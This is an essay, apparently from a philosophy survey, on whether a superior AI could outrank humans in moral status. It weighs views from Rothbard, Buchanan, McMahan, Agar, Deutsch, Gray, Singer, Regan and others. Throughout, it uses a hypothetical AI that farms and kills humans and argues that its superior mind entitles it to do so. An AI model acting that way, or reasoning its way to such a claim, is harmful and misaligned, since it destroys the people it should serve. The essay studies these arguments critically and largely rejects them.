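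Rothbard meant the exception to settle what humans may do to vampires. Awkwardly, if vampires are not wicked aggressors when they feed, they also seem to violate no one's rights. Suppose the AI will break down without the compound in human tissue and can get it nowhere else. It is then a vampire in Rothbard's sense, and he would apparently have to say that the AI and the humans may each kill the other without injustice. Reason is therefore not quite sufficient for rights in his theory, because the beings must also be able to survive without consuming one another. The exception would not apply if the AI could make the compound in a laboratory.

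Kant's account does not have this gap. A man who will die without a new heart may not take his healthy neighbour's heart. Likewise, the AI's need for the compound would not entitle it to take hers.

Rothbard's critics have noticed that his example of Martians can be used against him. Turčan (2020), in *K negatívnemu nazeraniu M. Rothbarda na myšlienku práv zvierat*, uses this example in a critique of his case against animal rights and pays particular attention to the argument from animals that prey on each other.

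Machan and Rothbard were both libertarians, but libertarianism does not settle whether cattle have rights. *Nozick's Libertarian Critique of Regan* (Milburn, 2018) lists Machan among several libertarians who reject animal rights, and also describes Jeremy Garrett's argument that libertarians should not reject them. Garrett thinks adult mammals may well have the sort of mental and emotional lives to which rights to life and liberty apply. He concludes that people who abhor aggression should be extremely reluctant to defend aggression against animals, even if they are unsure of the animals' status. The same caution would count against farming humans if the AI were merely unsure whether human reason is enough for rights.

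### Buchanan on accountability and equality

Allen Buchanan's version arose from a debate about enhancing humans. Some people worried that genetic engineering or brain implants might produce beings with a higher moral status than ours, but Buchanan doubted it. Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan understands a person as a being with the capacity for practical rationality, which enables it to hold others accountable and to be held accountable itself.

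People are accountable in this sense if they can give reasons and heed them. When a man floods the flat below, his neighbour can demand an explanation. He can offer an excuse, she can reject it, and he can be more careful in future. Nobody asks a cow to explain why it trampled a fence, and it cannot demand an explanation from the farmer who is about to slaughter it.

The capacity is not tied to any species. Agar imagines a sheep cybernetically modified to have the same mental powers as human persons, and says that it should then have the moral protections due to persons. Kant's first man could not rightly take that sheep's pelt. A rational AI would have the same protections, but to count as rational it would have to change what it does in response to reasons, not just produce plausible excuses.

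Buchanan says that a being's moral status depends on whether it has the capacity, not on how well it exercises it. His *moral equality assumption* is that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. People already differ widely in how well they reason, and we do not conclude that the best reasoners count for more. Buchanan thinks that someone who came to reason far better than before would probably be an improved person with the same moral status. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, argues that a higher status is possible, but suspects that Buchanan is right on this point.

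Accountability helps explain why reason and free will are enough for rights. If a being can understand and answer reasons, others can put their case to it and seek its agreement, which nobody can do with a cow. A superior mind may have better arguments, but it must still make them. The AI in the example seems to recognise this. When the woman asked what gave it the right to farm her, it replied with an argument, and she could look for the faulty premise.

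Christiano (2014) considers the view that, above a certain threshold, differences in rational capacity are like differences in natural talent, which call for some kind of redistribution but do not imply a difference in status. Christiano leans towards this view but does not find it entirely satisfactory. On this view, the AI's extraordinary mind would give it a reason to share some of what that mind produces with humans, but no claim to their bodies.

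David DeGrazia, a critic of Buchanan who thinks that beings of a higher status than persons are conceivable, concedes in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012) that Buchanan makes a decent case for excluding dogs. But Buchanan still assumes that all persons are equal, and he supports this with the example of human equality. That example includes nobody whose mind exceeds other people's by as much as theirs exceed a cow's. Buchanan himself warned against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

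### Whether humans have the free will that rights require

Buchanan says little about free will, but Machan's account depends on it. Machan follows Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". A person can be responsible for doing right only if she is free to choose either right or wrong. If rights exist to protect responsible choice, they have nothing to protect in a being that cannot choose.

Philosophers disagree about whether humans can choose in the required sense. *Libertarian* free will (unrelated to libertarian politics) requires choices that prior causes do not determine, so the person could have chosen differently even if the whole history of the world up to that moment had been the same. *Compatibilists* think a person can have free will even if prior causes determine everything she does.

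According to McMahan, most people who have said that free will separates humans from animals probably meant libertarian free will. Yet many philosophers have become convinced that humans do not have it, and many think the idea is incoherent.

McMahan develops this into a disturbing example about *supra-persons*, genetically enhanced individuals whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose that libertarian free will is coherent after all, and that people are right to think it important enough to ground a difference in moral status but wrong to think that they have it. If supra-persons did have it, they would have the capacity that people had always believed raised humans above animals, while humans and animals would both lack it.

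A superior being of this sort could accept step 1 of the reply, as the woman states it, and point out that she does not meet its condition. It would not need to invent a mysterious new ground for its status.

She could insist that humans do have libertarian free will. Machan argues that nothing in Darwin's theory rules this out. Natural selection has produced odd creatures such as the sea horse, whose males carry the young, and it might also have produced an animal that makes original choices. This shows that free will need not be a miracle, but not that humans have it. Machan also points out that environmentalists who urge people to behave responsibly assume that people can choose, but that assumption could be wrong.

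Alternatively, she could doubt that the AI has libertarian free will. McMahan's supra-persons are biological, whereas an AI that runs as a computer program seems a poor candidate, because the same program with the same inputs and the same random numbers will give the same output. Connecting it to a truly random source, such as decaying uranium, would make it less predictable but would not give it any more control. This is a poor defence for humans, though, because if rights require undetermined choices and nobody makes any, nobody has rights. By Machan's principle nobody has duties either, so the AI would not be entitled to farm humans, but it would not wrong them by doing so.

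The better answer is the compatibilist one, that the only freedom rights require is the ability to respond to reasons. Suppose the AI asks the woman to have another child for its breeding programme, and she refuses because the child would be killed at thirty. She would have considered agreeing if the AI had convinced her that the killing was over, so her refusal depends on her reason for it. Another woman, hypnotised to refuse, would do so whatever anyone told her. For a compatibilist, the first refusal is free and the second is not, even if prior causes determined both.

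Humans plainly have this sort of freedom, at least much of the time. If supra-persons could also make undetermined choices, they would have one more capacity that humans lack, but by step 4 that would take nothing away from humans.

However, the compatibilist answer has several costs.

If free will is only the ability to respond to reasons, it no longer sharply separates humans from cattle. A cow that has had a shock from an electric fence stays away from it, and in a loose sense the shock gave the cow a reason. To exclude the cow, free will must involve recognising reasons *as* reasons and being able to ask whether they are good ones. But this is what Kant meant by reason, so free will adds little to step 1, and a farmer can no longer appeal to it as a separate gift that only humans received.

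Another problem is that responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* identifies a premise behind most claims about enhanced responsibility. If responsibility depends on a person's capacities, and brain interventions can improve those capacities, they could also make the person more responsible. A superior AI would notice more reasons than any human and act on them more reliably, so it might be more responsible and might therefore claim a higher status. But greater responsibility usually brings heavier duties. People expect more of a doctor at the scene of a road accident than of a passer-by, but nobody thinks this entitles the doctor to use the passer-by's body for the doctor's own benefit.

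The compatibilist must also accept that the AI is free. Someone who says human choices are free even if genes and upbringing determined them cannot consistently deny the AI rights on the grounds that its training determined everything it does.

Finally, the answer will not persuade someone who is convinced that only an undetermined choice could make a being truly deserve praise or blame. That person will think that humans have only a substitute for the real free will the supra-person has. The compatibilist has to argue that undetermined choices were never necessary, perhaps by pointing out that the woman's refusal would not have been any more her own if it had been partly a matter of chance. This seems a strong point, but the dispute is very old and no experiment is likely to end it.

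The woman would be wise not to let her life depend on the outcome. She could drop free will from step 1 and rely on reason alone, as Buchanan in effect does. Korsgaard's reading of Kant makes this easier, because it concerns what people must presuppose when they choose. Someone deciding what to do has to weigh the reasons even if prior causes have already settled her decision.

### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

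Humans have chosen a capacity they happen to have as sufficient for rights. *A critique of reason*, a chapter published by Leiden University, calls reason an obvious candidate for the criterion because people often consider it a special quality, but leaves open at the outset whether it is decisive. McMahan is more suspicious of the view that there is only one threshold, with humans and superior beings equal above it and all animals below. He finds it "too congenial to be true" and says that it looks like a product of self-interest or conceit.

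The argument is not strictly circular, because step 1 does not mention humans, and a person could accept it and then discover that humans are less rational than they thought. But the conclusion depends mostly on step 1, and people who believe that step only because it protects them have no argument to offer the AI. They need grounds for it that a being with no stake in human survival could accept.

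Kant and Buchanan do offer such grounds. If rights are claims that one being can make on another, it makes sense that they belong to beings that can make claims and answer them. A bat's ability to find its way by echo has no comparable connection with rights. An AI that says rights depend on some capacity of its own must explain the connection too. Until it does, its proposal is open to the same suspicion of self-interest and has less to support it.

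There is also some evidence that people accept the principle even when it would disadvantage humans. Most people would think it wrong to farm Hume's feeble but rational creatures, even if humans could profit from it, and they would probably also think it wrong to slaughter Agar's sheep once it could ask them not to. Humans are the superior beings in both cases, so self-interest does not explain the judgement that reason protects the weaker party. However, it is easy to be generous to imaginary creatures. A better test would be whether people accepted a rational AI's refusal to do valuable work for them.

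The suspicion of bias is much more damaging to the claim that reason is *necessary* for rights, which humans need only if they want to go on farming animals. Humans benefit from that claim and lose nothing by it, and the arguments that reason is sufficient for rights do not support it. Korsgaard makes this point about Kant. Only rational beings have to presuppose that they matter, but this does not show that other beings don't matter. Similarly, Buchanan's account explains why we should reason with beings who can reason, but it does not justify eating other beings. The woman can therefore use the reply against the AI without defending her ancestors' treatment of cattle, and she is less open to the charge of bias if she does not defend it.

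Hume's creatures are inferior to humans in degree, since they have reason but less of it. Her cases therefore don't show what to think when the stronger party has a morally important capacity that the weaker one lacks altogether, as McMahan's supra-persons would.

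## The case for a moral status above that of persons

The woman's reply works best against a being that merely has more of what she has. People who think a superior being could outrank persons have to show both that a moral status above ours could exist and that something could qualify a being for it.

### Inviolability by degrees

If persons were absolutely inviolable, no being could have stronger protection than they do. McMahan argues that they are not, because an absolute ban needs a sharp boundary, and acts on either side of it may be almost alike. An absolute ban on torture would forbid the mildest act that counts as torture, even if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. Yet it would not cover an act that fell just short of torture and was only slightly less bad for the victim. McMahan calls this arbitrary. He concludes that most people really believe that every individual is violable,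 but to very different degrees.

If protection comes in degrees, a being could have more of it than we do. McMahan asks readers to suppose that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if this is the only way to stop about a thousand others from being wrongfully killed. He then brings in supra-persons, and supposes that besides their superior minds they have a greater capacity for well-being and live much longer. He finds the following figures not implausible:

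| Victim | Those saved | Number that would justify the killing |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Persons | About 1,000 |
| One person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | Persons | Perhaps 1,100 or 2,000 |

A supra-person counts for somewhere between 1.05 and 2 persons on McMahan's figures, which he made up for illustration, so a higher status could be modest. An AI with that status could not justifiably kill the woman to save ten of its own kind, let alone to obtain a useful compound. A supra-person would have to count for about a thousand times as much as a person before saving one supra-person could justify killing one person. The argument neither rules out nor supports a gap that large.

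It is also unclear whether the figures measure status. Supra-persons live longer and better lives than we do, so each of them loses more by dying, and nine hundred of them might lose more in total than a thousand of us. Someone who thought everybody had the same status and equal losses counted equally could therefore accept every number in the table. A better test would give supra-persons our lifespans and capacity for happiness, so that only their minds were superior. It is much less obvious that nine hundred of these supra-persons should count for as much as a thousand of us.

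### More of what humans already have

Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three possible ways for a being to have a higher status than ours. The most direct is to have vastly more of something that already matters. A being with far greater joys and sufferings might outrank us if status depends on pleasure and pain, a far better reasoner might if it depends on reason, and a being capable of much richer friendship, work and play might if it depends on flourishing.

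People do not rank each other in this way, however. Somebody who feels every joy and disappointment intensely does not deserve more consideration than a placid neighbour, and a brilliant worker does not deserve more than a mediocre one. If having more of such a capacity makes no difference to status among humans, defenders of a higher status must explain why it would make a difference beyond the human level.

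Schwitzgebel sees two ways around this. A being might have so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference in amount became a difference in kind. Or it might have the same formal status as everyone else but usually take priority because it had more at stake. Utilitarians, for example, give equal weight to equal amounts of pleasure in humans and mice, but they expect a human life to contain more of it.

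The second way would not give the AI what it wants, because each time it killed someone, it would have to show that it gained more than the victim lost. It could not simply appeal to its rank. The first way is more promising for the AI, but it depends on the new kind of capacity that the extra amount is supposed to produce.

### A capacity that humans lack

McMahan also relies on a difference in kind, since he suspects Buchanan is right that merely improving existing capacities would not raise moral status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged in our ancestors when evolution improved several simpler capacities together. McMahan suggests that enhancing many human capacities at once might likewise produce something that no human has to any degree.

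He admits that it is hard to imagine a capacity we lack that would matter morally, but he suggests two. One is undetermined free will, which people may be wrong to think they have. The other is direct experience of other minds. A supra-person might divide its consciousness, feeling someone else's mental states from the inside while also reflecting on them from its own point of view.

McMahan connects this capacity to moral status through moral agency. Many people think empathy is relevant to moral agency, and perhaps necessary for it. Many philosophers think a being must be a moral agent to have the higher status of persons. So a capacity that served moral agency better than empathy does would at least be the kind of capacity that could affect moral status.

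A human nurse has to judge a silent patient's pain from his face, while a supra-person nurse would feel it. The second might well be the better nurse, but it does not follow that killing her would be worse. The philosophers McMahan mentions think that moral agency is *necessary* for high status, which does not imply that better moral agents have higher status. If they did, perceptive and kind people would already outrank dull and selfish ones. The example also creates a problem for an AI that farms humans, because an AI with this capacity would feel the woman's fear as it told her the date of her death, and so would have less excuse than anyone for disregarding that fear.

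Schwitzgebel's second argument does not depend on identifying the capacity. Suppose sea turtles have X, the capacity for pleasure and pain, but not Y, the capacity to consider ethical norms and follow them. Humans have both. A superior being might have X, Y and a further capacity, Z, that we cannot conceive of, and Z might raise it above us as Y raises us above turtles.

Anyone who thinks that status has only one ground can dismiss Z, whatever it is, as Kantians can if they hold that only practical reason counts. Pluralists, who think that status has more than one ground, cannot dismiss Z so easily, because they have no clear reason to believe that humans have every capacity that confers status. Many people face this problem, since anyone who gives animals some status for their feelings and persons a higher status for their reason is already a pluralist.

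Pluralists can still reply that even if a list might be incomplete, it doesn't follow that anything is missing from it. McMahan finds it suspicious that the final threshold should fall just below humans. This gives pluralists a reason to look harder for Z, but it is not evidence that Z exists, and McMahan concedes that his speculations about supra-persons "prove nothing".

### From three known statuses to a fourth

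Agar goes further than McMahan and argues that a status above that of persons probably exists. He calls the beings that would have it "post-persons". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many philosophers recognise at least three moral statuses. Rocks have a status of zero, sentient animals such as sheep and toads count for something, and persons count for more.
2. All three fall within the range of mental powers that we know about.
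3. The range above us has no limit. Knowledge of English has a ceiling, because nobody could know more English than all its speakers know between them. Mathematics has no such ceiling, and practical reasoning resembles mathematics in this respect.
4. It is therefore unlikely that no further status lies anywhere above us.

Agar compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Scientists who think intelligent life probably exists elsewhere generalise from a single planet. Agar considers his argument stronger because he generalises from three statuses, although he accepts that it shares the weaknesses of other inferences from very few cases.

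The series from rock to sheep to person contains only two examples of beings that matter, because a rock has zero status. Agar counts zero as a status because one can choose to sacrifice a rock, whereas it makes no sense to sacrifice the concept of roundness. The two steps in the series are also quite different. A sheep ranks above a rock because it has feelings, and a person ranks above a sheep because she can reason. Neither step involves a being that already had practical reason and rose in status by getting more of it.

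Persons vary a great deal in how well they reason, but their moral status is the same throughout that range. This is some evidence that more practical reason doesn't raise status. Agar would reply that the human range is a tiny part of an unlimited one, and that a much larger improvement might still make a difference. This is a fair answer, but it means that the evidence from persons doesn't support either side.

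A range of ability can be unlimited without containing any more categories. A baby cannot read, a six-year-old can read some words, and a literate adult can read more or less anything in her language. She could always learn to read faster, but nobody infers from these three stages that there must be a fourth. Reason may or may not be like literacy in this way, and we can't find out by counting the stages so far.

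The comparison with extraterrestrial life also supports Agar's argument less than he suggests. Astronomers know that there are billions of other planets and that the same laws of nature apply to them, so what happened on Earth could have happened elsewhere. Nobody knows anything comparable about moral statuses above that of persons, so one inhabited planet may be better evidence for a second than three statuses are for a fourth. Agar's argument gives people a reason not to be certain that theirs is the highest status, but it does not make a higher one likely.

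### A status that nobody below it could describe

Buchanan finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until somebody says what would qualify a being for it. People can easily imagine a mind that reads and absorbs all twenty volumes of the Oxford English Dictionary in a few minutes, but not one that proves the square root of two is a fraction, because that is impossible. If nobody can imagine what would raise a being above persons, perhaps that is impossible too.

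Agar has a different explanation. If a cognitive capacity makes a being a person, then a higher status would presumably depend on a cognitive capacity too. He thinks beings who lack such a capacity typically cannot understand it properly. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is, roughly, that no consistent set of rules for arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. Someone who really understands its proof can work through the key steps with pencil and paper, however slowly. Likewise, anyone who really understood how post-persons reason could reason that way too, and would therefore be a post-person herself, even if the others thought her unintelligent.

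The AI in the example could therefore never fully explain to the woman why she ranks below it, because if she understood the explanation, she wouldn't rank below it. She could notice only the effects, such as beings like her suffering more often than beings like the AI, and she would notice the same effects if the AI were an ordinary tyrant. Agar acknowledges that we should also expect to be unable to describe a higher status if none exists.

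He may also overstate how little we could understand. A man blind from birth can learn what sight detects and why it is useful. Readers of McMahan understand enough about the idea of directly feeling another person's pain to argue about whether it matters morally. So an AI that claimed a higher status should be able to tell us something about the grounds for that status, and we could reasonably be suspicious if it said nothing.

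### Taking a superior being's word for it

Agar's solution is to defer to beings who lack our limitations, as long as they are sincere. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because people who are better at mathematics do. He extends this to morality using the philosopher Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and ideally informed. Agar thinks post-persons would come closer to this ideal than we do, so their conclusions about status would be more likely to be true.

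The mathematical case is much easier. A doubter can check that a third is 0.333 recurring, and that three times this is both 0.999 recurring and 1. Mathematicians also have nothing to gain from the answer. A doubter can't check the AI's verdict on the woman's status in this way, and the AI stands to gain from it. The same problems arose with Nozick's morally advanced visitors.

Sincerity doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes only lying. Many slaveholders sincerely believed that the people they owned were inferior, and their better education did not make them better judges of this. Agar expects post-persons to find many uses for persons, including in medical research, so they would have a strong motive to conclude that persons are inferior. He also distinguishes enhancing a being's moral status from enhancing its moral dispositions. A being could therefore outrank us without being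 any fairer than we are when its own interests are involved.

Some testimony would deserve more weight. It would be worrying if several superior beings with nothing to gain from humans independently concluded that we ranked below them, and more worrying if they accepted that a greater being could outrank them on the same grounds. Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI would add very little, since they would probably share the same mistakes.

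There are no post-persons to consult yet, so Agar has to predict what they would say. Because he bases that prediction on the argument from three statuses, deferring to post-persons adds no independent support for now.

### Beings that cannot be counted one by one

Equality normally means that each person counts once, but the third route in *Superhuman Moral Standing* relies on the possibility that some AIs can't be counted as separate individuals. This route doesn't require the superior being to have better or stranger capacities than ours.

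Schwitzgebel imagines what he calls a fission-fusion monster, an AI with a roughly human mind that can divide and merge at will. On Monday it is one individual, and on Tuesday it splits into a thousand copies that do different jobs. On Wednesday the copies merge into a single individual with all their memories. On Thursday it splits again, and two hundred of the copies permanently lead separate lives.

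It is hard to say how many votes the monster should have. If every copy gets one, it can divide just before an election and choose the winner. If all the copies share a single vote, those that want to live independently will have almost no say. They might be under pressure to merge back into the others, which could resemble a death sentence. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer. People might treat the monster as one individual for some purposes and give it more weight for others, which he suggests would be a partly superhuman status.

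Computer programs are easy to copy, so this is perhaps the least speculative of the three routes. It is also the least useful to an AI that wants to farm people. A village of a thousand has a thousand times as many claims as a nearby hermit, and rescuers might reasonably go to the village first. But having more claims does not give the villagers a higher rank, so they have no right to breed hermits and kill them.

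### Whether any mind could be higher in kind

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be as far above ours as ours are above those of animals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. A child who watches a man cut a groove in a piece of wood cannot usefully copy him until she guesses what the groove is for. Deutsch holds that people create all new knowledge this way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that an alien or an AI would have to do the same. He therefore counts every being that can think as a person, and wants all of them to have full "human" rights.

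He considers the worry that humans might be to AIs as insects are to humans, and rejects it with an argument from the theory of computation:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a certain basic set of operations is *universal*, which means that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense.
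4. So humans can think anything that an AI can think, given enough time and memory.
5. Technology can make up for any shortage of either.

If Deutsch is right, the woman and the AI share something that the cow lacks, and the AI is superior to her only in degree. The argument weakens Agar's position most, because it implies that humans could in principle follow any form of reasoning. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes a stronger claim from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that believing in things that only superhumans could explain is like believing in the supernatural.

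The step from computing to understanding is open to doubt. Suppose an AI needs a trillion simple calculations to produce one word of an argument. If the woman did one calculation a second without stopping, she would need more than 30,000 years to work out that word by hand, and she might still have no idea what it meant. One participant in the online discussion similarly argued that someone could use an endless notebook to compute an enormous number without being able to grasp the result. Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, so the universality of computers cannot by itself show that humans can explain everything.

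Another participant argued that limits of quantity can become limits of kind, because a mind with finite memory can only hold theories up to a certain complexity. Deutsch would reply that the mind could be given more memory. But the woman on the farm has the brain she was born with and no access to the AI's technology, so it is not clear that we can learn much about her status by considering a woman with a vastly enlarged brain.

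Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection when he interviewed Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Some adults struggle with tasks as simple as reading a driving licence, and Patel asked whether the theory fails if they cannot explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that if the difficulty affects 24% of a population, the cause must be the brain's software, not its hardware. On this answer, people who struggle are still universal explainers because of what they could learn. Deutsch accepts that some people have brain damage so severe that they would need new hardware, and his answer does not cover them.

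Deutsch's theory also concerns only thinking, so it doesn't rule out an AI with a trillion times our capacity for pleasure, or one with undetermined free will. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he tentatively assumes that attributes such as consciousness arrived together with the ability to explain, in a single jump, and that none of them can come separately. But he says that we have little explanation of any of them.

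On Deutsch's view, an AI can be impressive without being a person. He thinks a person could decide to lose a chess game in an interesting way, which a chess program cannot do. More recently, The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, because he thinks human thinking is mainly choosing what to aim at. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough by itself, because mathematicians chose that problem long ago. So for Deutsch the AI on the farm is either a person like the woman or not a person at all, and it does not outrank her in either case.

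### Whether enhancement could lower moral status

Everyone discussed so far assumes that greater powers, if they affect a being's moral status, raise it. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that they lower it, because moral status depends on vulnerability. On this account, the more easily a being can suffer mental or physical harm, the more protection it deserves and the higher its status.

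Gray expects radically enhanced humans to control their own mental states. Doctors already treat some psychiatric and movement disorders with electrodes in the brain, and researchers have changed how mice feed and hunt by using light to activate particular brain cells. More advanced versions of these techniques might let people turn down fear, grief and pain at will. Gray admits that the technology is a long way off, but concludes that such people would have a lower moral status than we do, because so much less could hurt them.

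Two cases are meant to support this. In the first, a patient needs an organ that could come from a donor at either of two modern hospitals. Only one hospital uses anaesthetics and painkillers, so the operation would be riskier and more painful at the other. It seems better to take the organ from the donor who will not suffer, and Gray compares that donor to an enhanced person. The second case is a sinking ship like the *Titanic*. McMahan's view seems to imply that supra-persons should board the lifeboats first. Gray would put them last, because they could switch off their terror of drowning and the pain of the freezing water, and because they would already have had more experience in the same number of years.

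The hospital case shows which operation would do less harm, but it doesn't show that one donor has a lower status than the other. Even if the two donors had the same status, it would be better to operate in the hospital with the anaesthetic. Gray mentions Jo Cameron, a woman of 71 who feels very little anxiety and described childbirth as a tickle. Hardly anyone would think this makes it less wrong to kill her.

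Drowning would be bad for the ship's ordinary passengers partly because it would hurt and frighten them, but mostly because it would end their lives. A supra-person with centuries of rich experience ahead would lose more, and in that respect would be more vulnerable. Vulnerability could therefore be a reason to save either passenger, depending on whether pain or loss matters more.

It is just as hard to say how vulnerable an AI would be. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that robots are practically invulnerable because people can store copies of them, which would give them very little status on Gray's theory. Deutsch disagreed, arguing that an AI that runs a copy of itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware. Copying therefore leaves the AI with less, and a court could still punish it with a fine.

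Even if Gray is wrong to measure status by vulnerability alone, the theory exposes an assumption in the AI's speech to the woman that whatever makes it stronger also makes it matter more. But people usually give extra protection to those who are easily hurt, such as children and the sick, and some of the AI's advantages might be reasons to worry about it less.

The same theory might also place cattle above humans, since a cow can do very little to protect itself from harm. Gray replies that animals probably have much less rich inner lives than we do and cannot feel some of our deepest kinds of sadness and loss, but that this is an empirical question nobody can yet answer. If animals turned out to be far more susceptible to emotional pain than we think, Gray would accept that their status should rise. Regarding a dairy cow as we regard a human would be strange, but Gray thinks it would be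 far better than how we treat cows now.

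## Views that start from the capacity to suffer

Gray's theory ties moral status to how easily a being can suffer harm. Many defenders of animals start from the simpler claim that pain matters because of what it is like for whoever feels it, whatever else that individual can do. If they are right, the woman in the settlement can answer the AI without mentioning reason or free will. Her answer is that she can suffer and that her life can go well or badly for her, however powerful the AI's mind is.

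Cattle can suffer too, so her answer also protects them and fails Rorty's test, which ruled out any argument that would do so. The philosophers who give this answer count that in its favour. They already think that humans owe animals far more than they give them, and they distrust any principle that would let people refuse to be farmed by the AI and go on farming animals as before.

### Equal weight for equal interests

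Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is "Can they suffer", rather than whether they can reason or talk. Utilitarianism.net's *Study Guide* to Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) quotes the line. In the book, Singer, an Australian philosopher, builds on it the principle of *equal consideration of interests*, which requires people to give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them.

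Singer applied the principle to extraterrestrials in Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (2017). He held that how bad a pain is depends only on its intensity and duration, not on the sufferer's species or home planet. His students unanimously say no when he asks whether scientists could rightly have killed and dissected E.T., the alien in Steven Spielberg's film, for very interesting research. Singer likes the example because people have no history of eating E.T.'s kind or putting them in circuses, and so no habits to defend. By the same reasoning, an AI that had farmed humans for generations would be a poor judge of what it owed them.

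Under this principle, intelligence does not by itself make a being's interests count for more. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer borrows Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the property or persons of others". Singer asks how intelligence can entitle humans to use animals if it does not entitle a genius to use an ordinary person for his own ends. The woman can likewise ask how the AI's superior intelligence could entitle it to farm humans.

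The philosopher Michael Huemer defended a similar view on Econlib, an economics website, against the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks that the suffering of intelligent beings matters much more than that of less intelligent ones. Huemer borrows a case in which two people have headaches and there is only one aspirin. Hardly anyone would give it to the person with the higher IQ on the grounds that a clever person's headache is worse. He also imagines a hospital that has run out of anaesthetic, where the anaesthetist offers the patient a drug that will make him temporarily stupid. No sensible patient would agree to an operation in which he would feel every cut but supposedly not be intelligent enough for the pain to be bad.

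Intelligence can still affect how much a being suffers. If the woman knows that she will die at thirty, she may dread it for years, which a cow cannot do. Singer can accept this, because dread is a kind of suffering. But greater intelligence gives the AI no general advantage, since a greater mind might find more things to dread, or might bear pain calmly, knowing exactly when it would stop.

### Rights for every subject of a life

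The American philosopher Tom Regan wanted animals to have stronger protection than utilitarian calculation gives them. The lecture notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights* include one of his objections to utilitarianism, which is that it allows a good enough end to justify any means. In his example, a man secretly kills his rich, bad-tempered aunt and gives much of her money to a children's hospital. If the children gain more than the aunt loses, a utilitarian will have trouble explaining what he did wrong. An AI that used the compound in human tissue to help sick AIs could defend its farm in the same way.

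Regan's alternative starts from what he called a *subject of a life*. The Vegetarian Site's *Tom Regan* lists its main marks as perception, desire, belief, memory, intention and a sense of the future. A being either is a subject of a life or is not, and Regan concluded that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, which does not depend on their usefulness to anybody. The woman and a cow would have equal inherent value, and so would the AI if it has any mental life.

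Regan argues that such beings have a right to respectful treatment. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), the National Humanities Center's extract from his book, he says that nobody may treat them as resources for others, and that the combined benefits to others cannot justify intentionally harming one of them. He placed this view in Kant's tradition but dropped Kant's requirement that only moral agents qualify. In *The Philosophy of Animal Rights*, which a website reposted in 2025, he says more bluntly that nobody has a right to benefit from violating another's rights. On this view, the AI cannot justify its farm by how much it gains.

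The drawback of this view is that it is equally strict about animals. It would forbid scientists to kill one rabbit for an experiment even if this were the only way to save thousands of children. Many people find that hard to accept, and a superior being might find it just as hard to accept that it may not kill one human to save thousands of AIs.

### Animals as ends in themselves

Korsgaard's argument from what people presuppose when they choose also leads her to include animals among the beings morality protects, although Kant excluded them. In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard (2011) agrees with Kant that only rational beings can make moral laws together, but she argues that those laws can protect other beings too. A country's law against murder, for example, protects foreign visitors who had no part in passing it.

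She extends the protection to animals because, on her revision of Kant, people value themselves as living creatures and not just as reasoners. Suppose the woman decides that a medical discovery is not worth the pain of the experiment it requires. Her reason has to be that the pain is bad for her. It cannot simply be respect for her own choice, because there is no choice to respect until she decides. If she expects every rational being to take her pain seriously, she must also take a cow's pain seriously.

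Kant thought people may use each other's services only in ways the other person could consent to. Animals cannot give informed consent, so Korsgaard asks what they would plausibly agree to if they could. She suggests an arrangement must be fair, benefit both sides and let the animal live something like its own sort of life. Keeping guard dogs might meet this standard, as might taking wool, milk or eggs from animals kept in proper conditions, but killing an animal early for its meat or pelt would not.

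The AI's settlement fails this test no matter how good the food and medicine are. The woman can also refuse in words, so the AI does not have to guess her answer. An AI that traded medicine for hair clippings with people who were free to decline might pass.

### A being with more to gain

Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020) point out in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* that equal consideration systematically favours whoever has more welfare at stake. For example, it favours saving a drowning person over a drowning mouse. People rarely object to this, perhaps because they have always been the ones with more at stake.

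In *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a *utility monster* that gains enormously more from any sacrifice of others than those others lose. If morality requires us to maximise total happiness, we should apparently all end up "in the monster's maw". Maximising average happiness instead doesn't help, Nozick points out, because one person could then kill everybody else, as long as this made the killer ecstatic and therefore happier than the average had been.

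Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people might one day build something like the utility monster, which utilitarians could once dismiss as a philosopher's invention. They call a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*, and describe nine ways to make a digital mind into one. For example, a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. It might also use less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

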